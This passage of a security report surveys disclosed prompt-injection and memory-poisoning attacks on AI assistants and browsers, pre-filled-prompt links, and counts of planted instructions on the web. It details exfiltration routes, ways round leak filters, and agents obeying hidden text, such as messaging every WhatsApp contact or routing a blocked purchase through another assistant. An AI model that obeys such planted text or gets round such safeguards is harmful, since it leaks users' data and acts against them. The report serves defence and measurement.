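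Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The likelihood rating is defensible, since the user had to upload a hostile document and keep talking, only paying subscribers had the feature, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved something. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant. He had reported the underlying technique more than a year earlier. Techzine reports that Google had responded to similar earlier attacks by restricting the links Gemini could display, which blocked the known way of extracting data, but had not changed the delayed use of tools.

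OpenAI and Google thus both blocked a route for sending data out but left open a way to plant instructions. This reduces the harm, because a planted memory can no longer send out the user's conversations by that route. It does not affect a planted note that the Alder is the best kettle, because that note works by changing the assistant's own answer.

The third memory case concerns Amazon Bedrock, a kit for building agents. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a travel chatbot that the researchers built with Bedrock. The chatbot could read websites and book, look up or cancel trips. The researchers used Amazon's standard prompts, turned on memory, and left off Amazon's optional filter, Guardrails.

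In their scenario, an attacker persuades the user to give the chatbot the address of a page that lists American national parks and has invisible instructions below the list. The chatbot answered normally. When the session ended, Bedrock had a model summarise the conversation, including the text of the page, and stored the summary. The invisible instructions targeted the summarising step. The summary listed what the user had wanted and what the assistant had done, and added the attacker's instructions under an invented "validation goal".

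Several days later, the user came back to book a trip. Bedrock put the stored summary into the new session's system instructions. The agent booked the trip and also sent the details to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contained them. Developers can set Bedrock to keep such summaries for up to a year.

This attack used the compaction channel, so it didn't need a memory command during the conversation or a later "yes". The user saw nothing wrong in either session. Checking the chatbot's replies in the first session would not have revealed the attack, because the harmful text went only into the summary. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected one person at a time.

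Amazon told Unit 42 that Guardrails and Bedrock's other protections make such attacks easy to mitigate. Unit 42 accepts this for the attack it demonstrated and does not call it a vulnerability in Bedrock. But it reports no test with Guardrails on, so the article gives no evidence of how well Guardrails would have worked. The attack shows what could happen if a developer turned on memory and left Guardrails off.

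### Cases from the second half of 2026

In July 2026, Constantin (*AI agent security*, 2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days, including through attacks on Claude for Chrome and memory poisoning. At the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas the following month, the security company Zenity presented more than 20 problems in AI browsers and browser extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The details below come from journalists' accounts.

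Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a test in which researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas agent to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. Hidden instructions on the sign-up page directed the agent to open WhatsApp in the browser, where the user was logged in, and send the same message to every contact, which it did. The message invited recipients to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread through anyone who asked a similar agent to sign up for them. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated that kind of spread in 2023, but only in a mock email application.

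Atlas put a tablet in the basket of a logged-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safety measures stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. This last step required no planted text because the request appeared to come from the customer.

SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports an attack, from the same research, that resembles memory poisoning. A malicious website took the browser quickly through a series of addresses, so that its history suggested the user had visited pornographic sites or looked up embarrassing illnesses. An assistant that summarised the history would repeat this. Like the invented recall of rival kettles, the false record contains no command and can outlast the session, but it is stored in the browser's history rather than in the assistant's own notes. All the browsers Zenity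 tested were susceptible.

According to SC Media, Google was the only vendor to fix everything Zenity had reported to it. The others said that some flaws were not reproducible, already known or not worth fixing, although Perplexity did fix one that had let an attacker take over a whole computer through a calendar invitation. Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas the best protected, whereas SC Media writes that only Chrome with Gemini did well.

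Zenity had reported the Atlas results to OpenAI in January, before presenting them, and OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas since then. By August, OpenAI had also announced that it would withdraw the browser.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

A disclosed case shows that an attack was possible on one version of a product, with particular settings and wording. This can disprove a claim that the product is immune, and it can reveal a route few people had considered, such as Bedrock's end-of-session summary. It cannot provide an attack success rate or an end-to-end rate, because researchers publish the attempts that worked and seldom say how many failed. Rehberger is unusually open about failed attempts in his first ChatGPT post, but he does not say how many attempts his few successes through web pages took.

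Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks succeeded, because the result in an open conversation depends on what the user asks and on whether the assistant stays convincing through later questions. They said a fair test would need many topics, wordings and repetitions. They found the attacks easy to write, and their prompts often worked on the first attempt. In their tests on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, planted comments could influence suggestions in small examples but were much less effective inside larger programs. A demonstration on a nearly empty web page may similarly overstate how well an attack would work on a crowded one.

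The reports also don't show whether anyone was harmed. The people affected in these demonstrations were the researchers themselves or users they had invented. Headlines can obscure this, as in OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), the AI incident monitor's entry for the Gemini case, which is about a researcher's demonstration. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none, since someone who buys the Alder because of a planted note would have little reason to suspect a web page they read a month earlier.

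Some accounts that read like real cases describe hypothetical attacks. In the TechRadar article, an assistant reads a page about travel disruption, saves a hidden claim that a certain company is the official booking provider, and recommends that company a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. The article is retelling a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, which Faizan set out in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. The scenario is plausible, given what Rehberger and Unit 42 achieved.

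Readers also can't tell from a case report whether an attack still works. Rehberger's planted text for the Mac app stopped working in July 2024, and he found a replacement before OpenAI released its fix. Comet appeared to be repaired but turned out not to be. Vendors can change a model or filter without announcing it, so an old demonstration may have stopped working for reasons nobody outside the company knows, and a small change in wording may make it work again.

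## Disclosed cases of links that pre-fill the assistant's prompt

Companies put links with pre-filled prompts on live websites to promote themselves. Security researchers have also used such links in demonstrations to take data from test accounts.

### From the link to the input box

A web address can end in a question mark followed by named values, called parameters. Search engines have used parameters for decades. A search for kettles puts "kettles" in the address of the results page, often under the name q, for query. Many AI assistants follow the same convention, and Microsoft lists addresses of this form for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

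A click on such a link starts four steps:

1. The browser opens the assistant's site, where the user is often already logged in.
2. The site reads the parameter and copies its text into the input box.
3. Some products wait for the user to press enter. Others send the message at once.
4. The model receives the text as a user message, in a session that may include the user's memories and connected accounts, such as email.

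*Reprompt* (2026), a report by the data security company Varonis on one such attack, explains that products offer the parameter because it saves users effort and supports automation. Someone can set a browser to send questions typed in the address bar to an assistant. A teacher can give a class a link that opens a practice question, and a software company can add a link to its help pages that asks about a particular error. A summary button is useful too, if it asks only for a summary. In these cases the person who clicks knows roughly what the prompt will say, so an extra keystroke would be of little benefit to them.

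The assistant's reputation makes the link look safe. Phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link used to exploit one Copilot flaw, because it pointed to a real microsoft.com address (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Why there is no outside text to distrust

When an assistant fetches a page, the application can identify the text as coming from its own browsing tool, and so can label it, scan it, or keep it away from the user's data. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) reports that ChatGPT took the last approach by passing web addresses to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. SearchGPT was very easy to inject, but this alone did not expose private data. Tenable had to get SearchGPT to end its answer with a further instruction, which ChatGPT followed because it appeared in ChatGPT's own side of the conversation.

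In the same research, a link put Tenable's text directly into ChatGPT. The isolation made no difference, because it applied only to fetched pages.

When a link pre-fills a prompt, the site copies text from the link's address into the input box. Unless the product records at that point where the text came from, the model receives it as an ordinary user message. A defence that distrusts web content then cannot identify the text as foreign.

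A product can still check what a message asks for, regardless of who wrote it, and refuse to send a user's passwords to an unknown server. This check is better suited to stopping theft than promotion, because a request to remember a site looks normal in a user's message.

Tenable points out that a link's pre-filled prompt can also ask the assistant to summarize a web page containing hidden instructions, so that the injection on the page takes effect as soon as the user clicks the link.

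### A summary the user wanted and a memory they didn't

Microsoft published several of the promotional prompts it had found, with the names removed. In one, a financial blog asks the assistant to visit and summarise an article, and then to remember the blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics" in future conversations.

The user clicked a button that offered an AI summary, and nothing about the offer suggested that the assistant would also store a recommendation. But the prompt joins the two requests with "and" in one sentence, which the blog wrote in the first person, as if the reader were speaking. The assistant never receives the button's label, which is the only evidence that the user wanted just the summary.

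A model could still treat the second half as unusual, because people seldom ask an assistant to trust a source before they have read the summary. But some people, such as a researcher collecting sources on a subject, do have reasons to, and a model that refused them would be ignoring a legitimate instruction.

Microsoft demonstrated the effect with an invented website. After a user clicked the site's summary button, the assistant's saved memories included the site as a trusted source for future recommendations. The user had one chance to notice the prompt before clicking, because hovering over the button showed the full address that contained it.

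Some of the other prompts Microsoft describes instruct the assistant to treat a health service as a source of expertise, and the most aggressive instruct it to store whole passages of marketing copy, including product features. All of them came from real businesses, dozens in total. Microsoft also raises a risk that the businesses may not have intended. Many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts the site may give extra weight to what strangers post there.

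Microsoft gives no success rate for the prompts. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot. The prompts are good evidence that companies are trying to insert content into assistants' memories, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

### CometJacking

In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, published an attack on Comet, the Perplexity browser that Brave had attacked through a Reddit comment. LayerX put its prompt in a link, so it didn't need to plant text on any page. The link also had a second parameter, "collection". When LayerX set this to a value Comet didn't recognise, the assistant looked in its memory instead of searching the web.

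The prompt instructed the assistant to gather what it had previously helped the user with, such as emails and appointments, and send it to an outside server. In one test, the assistant copied the messages in a connected email account and sent them to LayerX. In another, it did the same with calendar invitations. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving, but it failed when the prompt included an instruction to encode the data first.

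Comet had a barrier similar to ChatGPT's. LayerX reports that routine tasks such as summarising a page used only the page's content, not the user's memory. The link bypassed this barrier because it opened a new question that appeared to come from the user, and an assistant may consult its memory to answer its user's questions. Olejnik, an independent researcher, likewise describes Comet treating a click on such a link as if the user had typed the instruction.

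LayerX reported the problem on 27 August 2025. According to CyberInsider, a second report, on data theft, followed a day later. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked both reports "not applicable". That response is hard to reconcile with a test in which a user's email left the account, although LayerX is the only source for the details of the test.

CometJacking read the assistant's memory but wrote nothing to it, so it is prompt injection without memory poisoning. It does show another way that memory makes prompt injection more harmful, since an attacker who reaches the memory needs only one session to steal a record of everything the assistant has helped with.

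### Prompts that ChatGPT, Copilot and Rovo sent at once

Months earlier, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) had reported the same weakness in ChatGPT, which inserted the text from a link and submitted it without asking the user. The example prompt told ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that instruction in memory. The link could also set which model answered and turn on web search.

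OpenAI took about three months to respond fully. Tenable reported the problem on 15 April 2025, and by the end of the month OpenAI said a fix had reached all users. In early May Tenable found that the problem persisted, and OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. On 11 July OpenAI said it had added protections against prompts being sent automatically. These rely on a browser header that shows whether a request came from the same site, another site or directly from the user. In principle, this lets ChatGPT distinguish a link on another site from an address the user typed.

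Varonis found a series of similar flaws in Microsoft's products. It disclosed one of them, Reprompt, in January 2026. When a user clicked a link to Copilot Personal, the consumer version, the attacker's prompt ran as soon as the page loaded. Copilot removed private data from the web addresses it requested, but only on the first request, so the researchers got the data out with a prompt that told Copilot to repeat the request. Their server then answered each request with a further instruction, which let them obtain the user's name and location, what Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab. Anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first instruction.

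Microsoft patched Reprompt, which had not affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. But in June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a link attack on that product's search page. The page's q parameter was meant for search queries, but Copilot also followed instructions in it. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the user's mailbox and put an email's subject line, which can contain a login code, in the address of an image. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing, before Microsoft's filter had made the image's code harmless. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

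The third report in the series, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), returned to Copilot Personal. On its own, the q parameter now only filled the prompt box, and the user still had to press enter. The researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't send its own prompt, and its explanations included an undocumented second parameter. Adding that parameter to the link made the prompt run automatically. The prompt could then search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found, which in one test included a password. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis doesn't explain why Reprompt had worked without the second parameter, but Microsoft may have changed Copilot between the two sets of tests.

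Atlassian, which makes the workplace programs Jira and Confluence, had the same problem in its assistant, Rovo. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could place a prompt in Rovo's chat and run it without a warning, a request for confirmation or a label showing that the text came from outside. The link didn't need to identify the victim's organisation, because Atlassian's site filled in the user's default one. Rovo can search more than 50 kinds of connected service, and the data could leave through a built-in agent that browses the open web. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

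Vendors rated these flaws very differently. Perplexity saw no security impact in CometJacking, whereas Microsoft marked SearchLeak critical. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft scored SearchLeak's severity at 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

### When the user has to press enter

Reading the prompt before sending it helps only if the input box shows all of it. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes an attack on Claude's website in which the link's pre-filled text contained invisible HTML tags. The user saw an ordinary request, but Claude also received hidden instructions, the first stage of a scheme to steal data. Anthropic fixed this flaw and was still working on the others in the chain when Oasis Security published.

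The user still had to press enter, and Oasis Security later said this was the one thing the attack relied on. The company's follow-up, *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, covers links that open Claude's desktop application instead of a website. Oasis describes the prompt in this case as one the user never wrote and never knowingly sent.

A promotional prompt probably does not need hidden text. A user who has just asked for a summary sees a message that begins by asking for one, and may well press enter without reading the rest.

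### Three attacks that resemble pre-filled prompts

Reports often group these links with other attacks that begin with a web address. Three of these other attacks work differently enough that a defence against pre-filled prompts might miss them.

The first case involves the address bar of OpenAI's Atlas browser, which accepted both web addresses and requests to the agent. Jordà (2025) showed in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* that a string could look like an address but contain a deliberate error. Atlas couldn't open it as an address, so it treated the whole string as a request from the user. The user had to click on the string or paste it into the bar. In the demonstration, the agent visited a site that the string named. Jordà also described the agent deleting files from the user's Google Drive, but only as a hypothetical example. His company, NeuralTrust, found and published the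 problem on the same day, 24 October 2025, so the report could not include a fix.

HashJack, an attack disclosed by Cato Networks, hides instructions after the # sign in a link to a legitimate website. Browsers normally use that part of the address locally and don't send it to the site, but the assistants in Comet, Edge and Chrome received the full address and could follow the hidden instructions. HashJack is closer to an injection on a page than to a pre-filled prompt, because the text arrives with the material the user is viewing and not in the user's message. The application could therefore mark the text as not written by the user. Hackread's *HashJack Attack Uses URL ‘#’ to Control AI Browser Behavior* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Perplexity had fixed the flaw by late November, while Google's Gemini remained exposed.

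LayerX also described an attack on ChatGPT's memory that involves no visible prompt. The user clicks a link to a malicious page while logged in to ChatGPT. The page makes the browser send a forged request to ChatGPT, and the browser attaches the user's login credentials, as it would for a genuine request. The forged request adds instructions to the user's ChatGPT memory. In LayerX's example, the user later asked for help with a program, and ChatGPT wrote code that would download more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT added a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss.

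Security engineers have known about such forged requests for many years, and ordinary web defences can stop them. When the attack writes to memory, it resembles direct access to the memory store more than prompt injection. LayerX withheld the technical details, which protects users but makes its claim hard to check.

### What the user saw, and what reached memory

The table sorts the cases by what the user could see, whether the prompt needed another action after the click, and what happened to memory.

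| Case | Could the user read the text before it took effect? | Did it run without a further step? | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional buttons | Yes, by hovering over the button | Yes, according to Microsoft | Written in Microsoft's demonstration |
| ChatGPT links (Tenable) | Only in the link's address | Yes | The example prompt asked for a write |
| CometJacking | Only in the link's address | Yes | Read |
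| Reprompt | First instruction only, in the address | Yes | Read |
| SearchLeak | Only in the link's address | Yes | Not involved |
| CoSnitch | Only in the link's address | Yes, with the extra parameter | Written, but through a web page |
| RovoBlast | Only in the link's address | Yes | Not involved |
| Claudy Day | In part | No, the user pressed enter | Not the stated aim, which was data theft |
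| Atlas address bar | Yes, disguised as an address | Yes, once in the address bar | Not involved |
| HashJack | Yes, after the # sign | It depended on the assistant reading the address | Not the main aim |
| Forged request | No | Yes | Written |

Most of these attacks steal data in a single session. The only evidence that a pre-filled prompt alone can plant a memory is Microsoft's demonstration and Tenable's example, and Tenable says only that ChatGPT "may" follow such a prompt. For CoSnitch, Varonis lists memory poisoning among the things a self-sending link could do, but its demonstration planted the notes by asking Copilot to summarise a page with hidden instructions. The notes stayed until the user deleted them, and in one test they led Copilot to describe a known security flaw as harmless.

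Even so, links very likely can write to memory, since ChatGPT and Copilot save things when their users ask. The kettle seller's link needs only this ordinary behaviour, whereas most of the data thefts had to get past a safeguard against sending private data out.

The thefts may have been carried out only by researchers. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and The Hacker News describes SearchLeak as a demonstration. The promotional links, however, were already on public websites and in emails when Microsoft found them.

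### How the products behave now

The promotional links can't run automatically on every assistant on Microsoft's list, although its post describes them as doing so when the user clicks. In the Claudy Day attack, the user had to press enter on Claude's website. Copilot Personal also required this in the most recent tests, unless the link contained the parameter that Microsoft has since disabled.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT sends pre-filled prompts automatically. OpenAI announced protections against this in July 2025, but four months later Tenable's *HackedGPT* said that ChatGPT submits the text from a link automatically. Tenable did most of that research on an older model. It confirmed that "several" of its findings still held on GPT-5 but didn't say whether this was one of them. LayerX ran its CometJacking tests on Perplexity in August 2025, and its account ends with the rejected report.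 Microsoft lists Grok as accepting pre-filled prompts but doesn't separately test whether Grok sends them. Microsoft's list has no address for Gemini, although the searches it recommends to security teams cover Gemini links.

None of these reports measures how often a pre-filled prompt works. For a promotional link, the end-to-end rate would be the share of visitors who click the button, multiplied by the share of those who press enter (if the product doesn't submit the prompt automatically) and by the rate at which the note is then written, retrieved and used. Microsoft's demonstration shows one successful write to the memory of one unnamed assistant. It doesn't show how often an assistant with such a note goes on to recommend the company, which is the link's purpose. A business with a busy website might be satisfied with a low rate, since the button takes almost no work to add and each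 visitor who clicks is another attempt.

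## Counts of injected instructions on the public web

Several teams have searched the public web for planted instructions to learn how common they are, who writes them and why. Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed search and also tested whether language models follow the instructions they found.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The researchers used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly one website.)

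The researchers searched for phrases because having a language model read that many pages would have cost too much. They collected known injection phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. They then substituted other verbs and nouns to make variants, which brought the list to 3,963 phrases.

The search found 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Many came from tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers separated these from actual injections. They grouped matches with the same wording and position so they could judge each group at once, and read the remaining unclear ones individually. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about eight pages in every million.

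The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by IP address and can find servers that no other site links to. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. A rate of injection can be calculated only from the Common Crawl figures, because the researchers searched the other two services for the phrases and have no count of the pages without them.

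Reviewers checked only about half of the counted matches by hand. The other 7,887 were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before the page itself. The researchers accepted these automatically, which is sensible because a phrase from their list has no ordinary use in a header.

The number of hosts may also overstate how many people are injecting instructions. One template, an order to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, and a header named X-LLM appeared on 1,017, each almost always once per host. These are very probably the same injections, in which case a single instruction accounts for half of all the hosts. Someone may have copied one server configuration a thousand times.

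### Who planted the instructions, and what for

In the Common Crawl data, site operators planted 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Just under 2% were in comments and forum posts, the route Brave used against Comet.

Comments look more important when counted by host than by page. They account for 81 of the 285 hosts, whereas job postings and listings account for 25. An operator can add a line to thousands of pages at once, so page counts mostly reflect the size of a few sites. For example, one template with a request for a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

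The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections by aim. An injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | What the text typically asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, or one word repeated millions of times |
| Content protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on the text, or no reuse of personal details |
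| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale phrase in a form or job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | A new task with no obvious purpose |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, a citation or a positive review |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | The developer's hidden instructions, or secret keys |

Most of this text targets scrapers, programs that collect pages in bulk, often to train language models. The most common template, with 3,504 injections, was an instruction to return random numbers. Some site owners combined it with a copyright notice, which is why disruption and content protection overlap so much. Employers put bot-detection instructions in job advertisements, so an applicant who lets an AI system write the application may send in a phrase that reveals it.

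The kettle line falls in the reputation category, which makes up about a tenth of the injections. Of these, 1,040 were promotions of a product or some content, 502 were demands for positive reviews, and 48 were promotions of a job candidate. Another 541 were copies, all on one host, of a text declaring each page the authoritative source on its subject and demanding that AI systems cite it. None of the categories covers instructions to save something in memory.

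Khodayari and colleagues found that the injections followed 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases, and that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright. They suggest that defenders start with these patterns. Both results partly follow from the search method, though, because a search for phrases that override earlier instructions will mostly find text that does so. It would have missed a page that only asked AI systems to call the Alder the best kettle, unless the page also contained one of the search phrases. A filter built on the 54 templates would therefore catch most of what this search caught, but nobody knows what share of all planted text that is.

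The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones. An assistant that mostly reads well-known sites would probably meet fewer than eight injections per million pages, unless someone had planted injections on pages because assistants were likely to read them.

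### Where the text sits on the page

About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display. Besides the headers, these were data written for search engines (1,996), comments in the code (675), and page metadata (221), such as the description that appears when someone shares a link.

The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. In January 2026 the researchers opened those pages in a browser and classified 2,703 of the injections as hidden and 236 as visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load.

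Their definition of hidden text was broad. It included text whose contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum in web accessibility guidelines. This covers white text on a white background, but also some pale grey text that most people can read. The definition also included text outside the visible part of the browser window, which may include lines a user could see by scrolling down.

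An injection's location also determines whether an assistant receives it. Text in a header reaches the model only if the application passes on the server's full response. Many assistants receive only extracted page text, so about half of these injections would not reach them.

### How often models followed the instructions

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 distinct ones, each with a page it came from. They gave each page, in four formats, to 13 models and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. They read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of the request.

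| Format | What the model received | Attack success rate | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's text with all code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

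The researchers attribute the difference to structure. In HTML, an injected instruction appears inside a comment or next to styling that hides it, which gives the model a reason to treat it as foreign. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues.

Some of the difference arises because HTML and raw responses are long. Many trials failed because the page exceeded the model's maximum context, and these counted as trials in which the model didn't follow the instruction. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, which is still well below the rate for plain text. This correction may be too small, because the failures were most common among the small models, which were also the most likely to comply.

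The snapshot is a better test of the explanation, because few of its trials failed and the rate was still only 1.1%. Another possible explanation is that the snapshot, an outline of what a browser displays, leaves out hidden text altogether, so the model has nothing to follow. Both explanations are reasons to keep the structure, but they differ on visible text, such as a Reddit comment, where the structure would give the model a much weaker clue.

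The plain-text rate may be too low. Extraction from a page's code leaves out headers, so the plain-text trials would not have included any of the 100 instructions that came from a header.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Across all formats, the two models of undisclosed size, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed five instructions in 800 trials. They pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for the small models. In six trials, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

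These rates apply to text that people had put on websites, most of it crude and aimed at scrapers. Nobody had adapted the instructions to the model or the task. Subtler payloads would also be hard to detect with this test, because an ordinary summary that favours one kettle does not replace the user's request. The results provide little evidence about whether an agent with tools would have acted on the text, since the models only wrote summaries.

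### Collections by Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint

In April 2026 Google described its search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages. Google's researchers searched for common phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match seemed out of place in the surrounding document, and then reviewed the results by hand.

Google found many pranks, such as an invisible request for AI systems to change their tone. Some sites tried to get assistants to promote a business, and at least one of these texts appeared to come from an automated marketing tool. Others tried to keep AI systems out, including one that directed them to a page that sends endless text, presumably to waste their resources. Still others wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Google considers this benign, although the same method could add misinformation.

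Google classed attempts to steal data or delete files as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and most of the malicious text seemed to come from individuals who were experimenting or joking. None of it made significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

The most widely repeated figure from Google's post is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute figures, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Part of the change could also come from the archive, because each edition of Common Crawl contains a somewhat different set of pages. The figure is therefore weak evidence of growth, and it doesn't show how common malicious injections are.

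Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, draws on the company's monitoring data. It gives 12 examples, including a betting site that posed as a well-known brand and a spa that wanted only positive reviews. Two related sites contained instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

The most elaborate example was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve the ad. Some were in invisible text, and others used encoded text or letters from other alphabets to get past keyword filters. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled an ad checker in use.

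Unit 42 rates severity by the action the injected text is meant to trigger, because it could not see which attacks worked. It therefore rates a comment with an order to delete a database as critical, even if no AI system ever obeyed it. In its data, 28.6% of the injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Unit 42 does not say how many injections these percentages represent.

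Unit 42 found that visible plain text was the most common way to deliver an injection, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed only 236 of 15,387 injections as visible. Headers explain part of the difference, since they make up half of Khodayari and colleagues' collection but are not among the delivery methods Unit 42 names. The definition of "hidden" may explain more. Two of Unit 42's visible examples are in page footers, which the other team may have counted as outside the window and therefore hidden. Unit 42 also used its own monitoring data, while Khodayari and colleagues used a public archive and two scanning services.

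*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, analyses ten live pages that matched one of four phrases. The pages included a donation link hidden in page metadata, a command to delete what may be backup files, and a footer that told AI systems to credit the site's author and mention his consulting work. One of the PayPal sites is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two collections together would count it twice.

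Sewani interprets this material as attacks already in use. He describes the PayPal text as a weapon meant for immediate execution, and takes the reuse of the same templates on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Some of his examples fit Google's description of pranks and experiments better. One page contains a request for a secret key and an instruction to AI systems not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. Another has a comment labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case someone inspects the code. The footer with the consulting advertisement also contains an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly. The shared templates could come from a common tool or from website owners copying jokes from one another.

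The dispute is mostly about intent, which is hard to infer from a line of text. An agent with access to a payment account could lose the $5,000 even if the author was joking. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both collections and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Promotional links and AI recommendation poisoning

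Only Microsoft's count concerns memory. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to get an assistant to remember a company for promotional purposes. Every prompt contained a phrase meant to make the effect last.

One of these businesses sold security products. Microsoft found no cases involving hackers or scammers, although one prompt promoted a site with an address easily confused with that of a well-known site.

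Microsoft traced the practice to free tools built for it. One tool it names is CiteMET, a package on npm, which is a public library of code for web developers. CiteMET supplies ready-made buttons that open an assistant with a prompt already written. Plugins for ordinary website software now do the same. Promoters call such tools an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a site to rank higher in search results) and promise that they will "build presence in AI memory".

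This marketing helps explain why respectable companies do it. A marketing department that already pays for a better search ranking may see the button as another form of promotion, and installing it takes no knowledge of prompt injection. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning and compares it to adware, software that shows people advertisements they never agreed to. The comparison holds even when the company deserves the recommendation, as a good recipe site might, because the user never chose to have the assistant favour it.

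The 50 prompts are attempts. Microsoft did not count how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how many later recommendations changed as a result. It gives its customers a query that finds employees who clicked on such links, but publishes no results from it. It also does not say how many links to assistants it reviewed, so the share that carried a memory instruction is unknown. The count also does not show whether a prompt went out in one email or a million.

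Microsoft considers the practice already widespread. Finding 31 companies in two months is weak evidence of that, but the search covered email and probably missed many buttons on web pages, so the actual number of companies could be much higher.

### What the searches miss

Phrase searches find crude attacks more easily than sophisticated ones. Khodayari and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound because their search could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised wording or in images. Someone who knows that filters look for certain phrases will avoid those phrases, as the writer of the glasses advertisement tried to do. The limits of phrase searches may therefore partly explain the low sophistication that Google reported.

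The counts also miss plausible false facts, but for a different reason. A page that reports an invented recall of the Alder's rivals contains no instruction, so there is no phrase to search for. Gemini, in Google's second step, probably wouldn't have flagged it either, because the claim fits a page about kettles. Researchers would have to check the facts to find such pages, and nobody has done that for a billion pages. No existing count covers the weak-signal payloads that an assistant may save to memory without any command.

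Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, which Google plans to study separately. It does not contain private email, chat messages or shared documents, where an attacker can choose the victim. A site can also hide planted text from the crawler by showing it only to AI agents.

Links with pre-filled prompts are mostly missing from the crawl studies too. Those studies looked for instructions addressed to an AI system that reads the page, whereas a summary button keeps its instruction in a link's address, often with spaces and punctuation replaced by codes. Microsoft found such links by decoding the addresses and looking for words such as "remember" and "trusted". Nobody seems to have published the same search on Common Crawl, although the buttons are on public pages and the archive keeps the code containing their links. Such a search would give a first estimate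 of how many websites try to write to the memory of their visitors' assistants.

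## Controlled tests of injection within one session

Researchers measure how often an assistant obeys planted text by running it many times on material they have prepared and recording both failures and successes.

### How a test works

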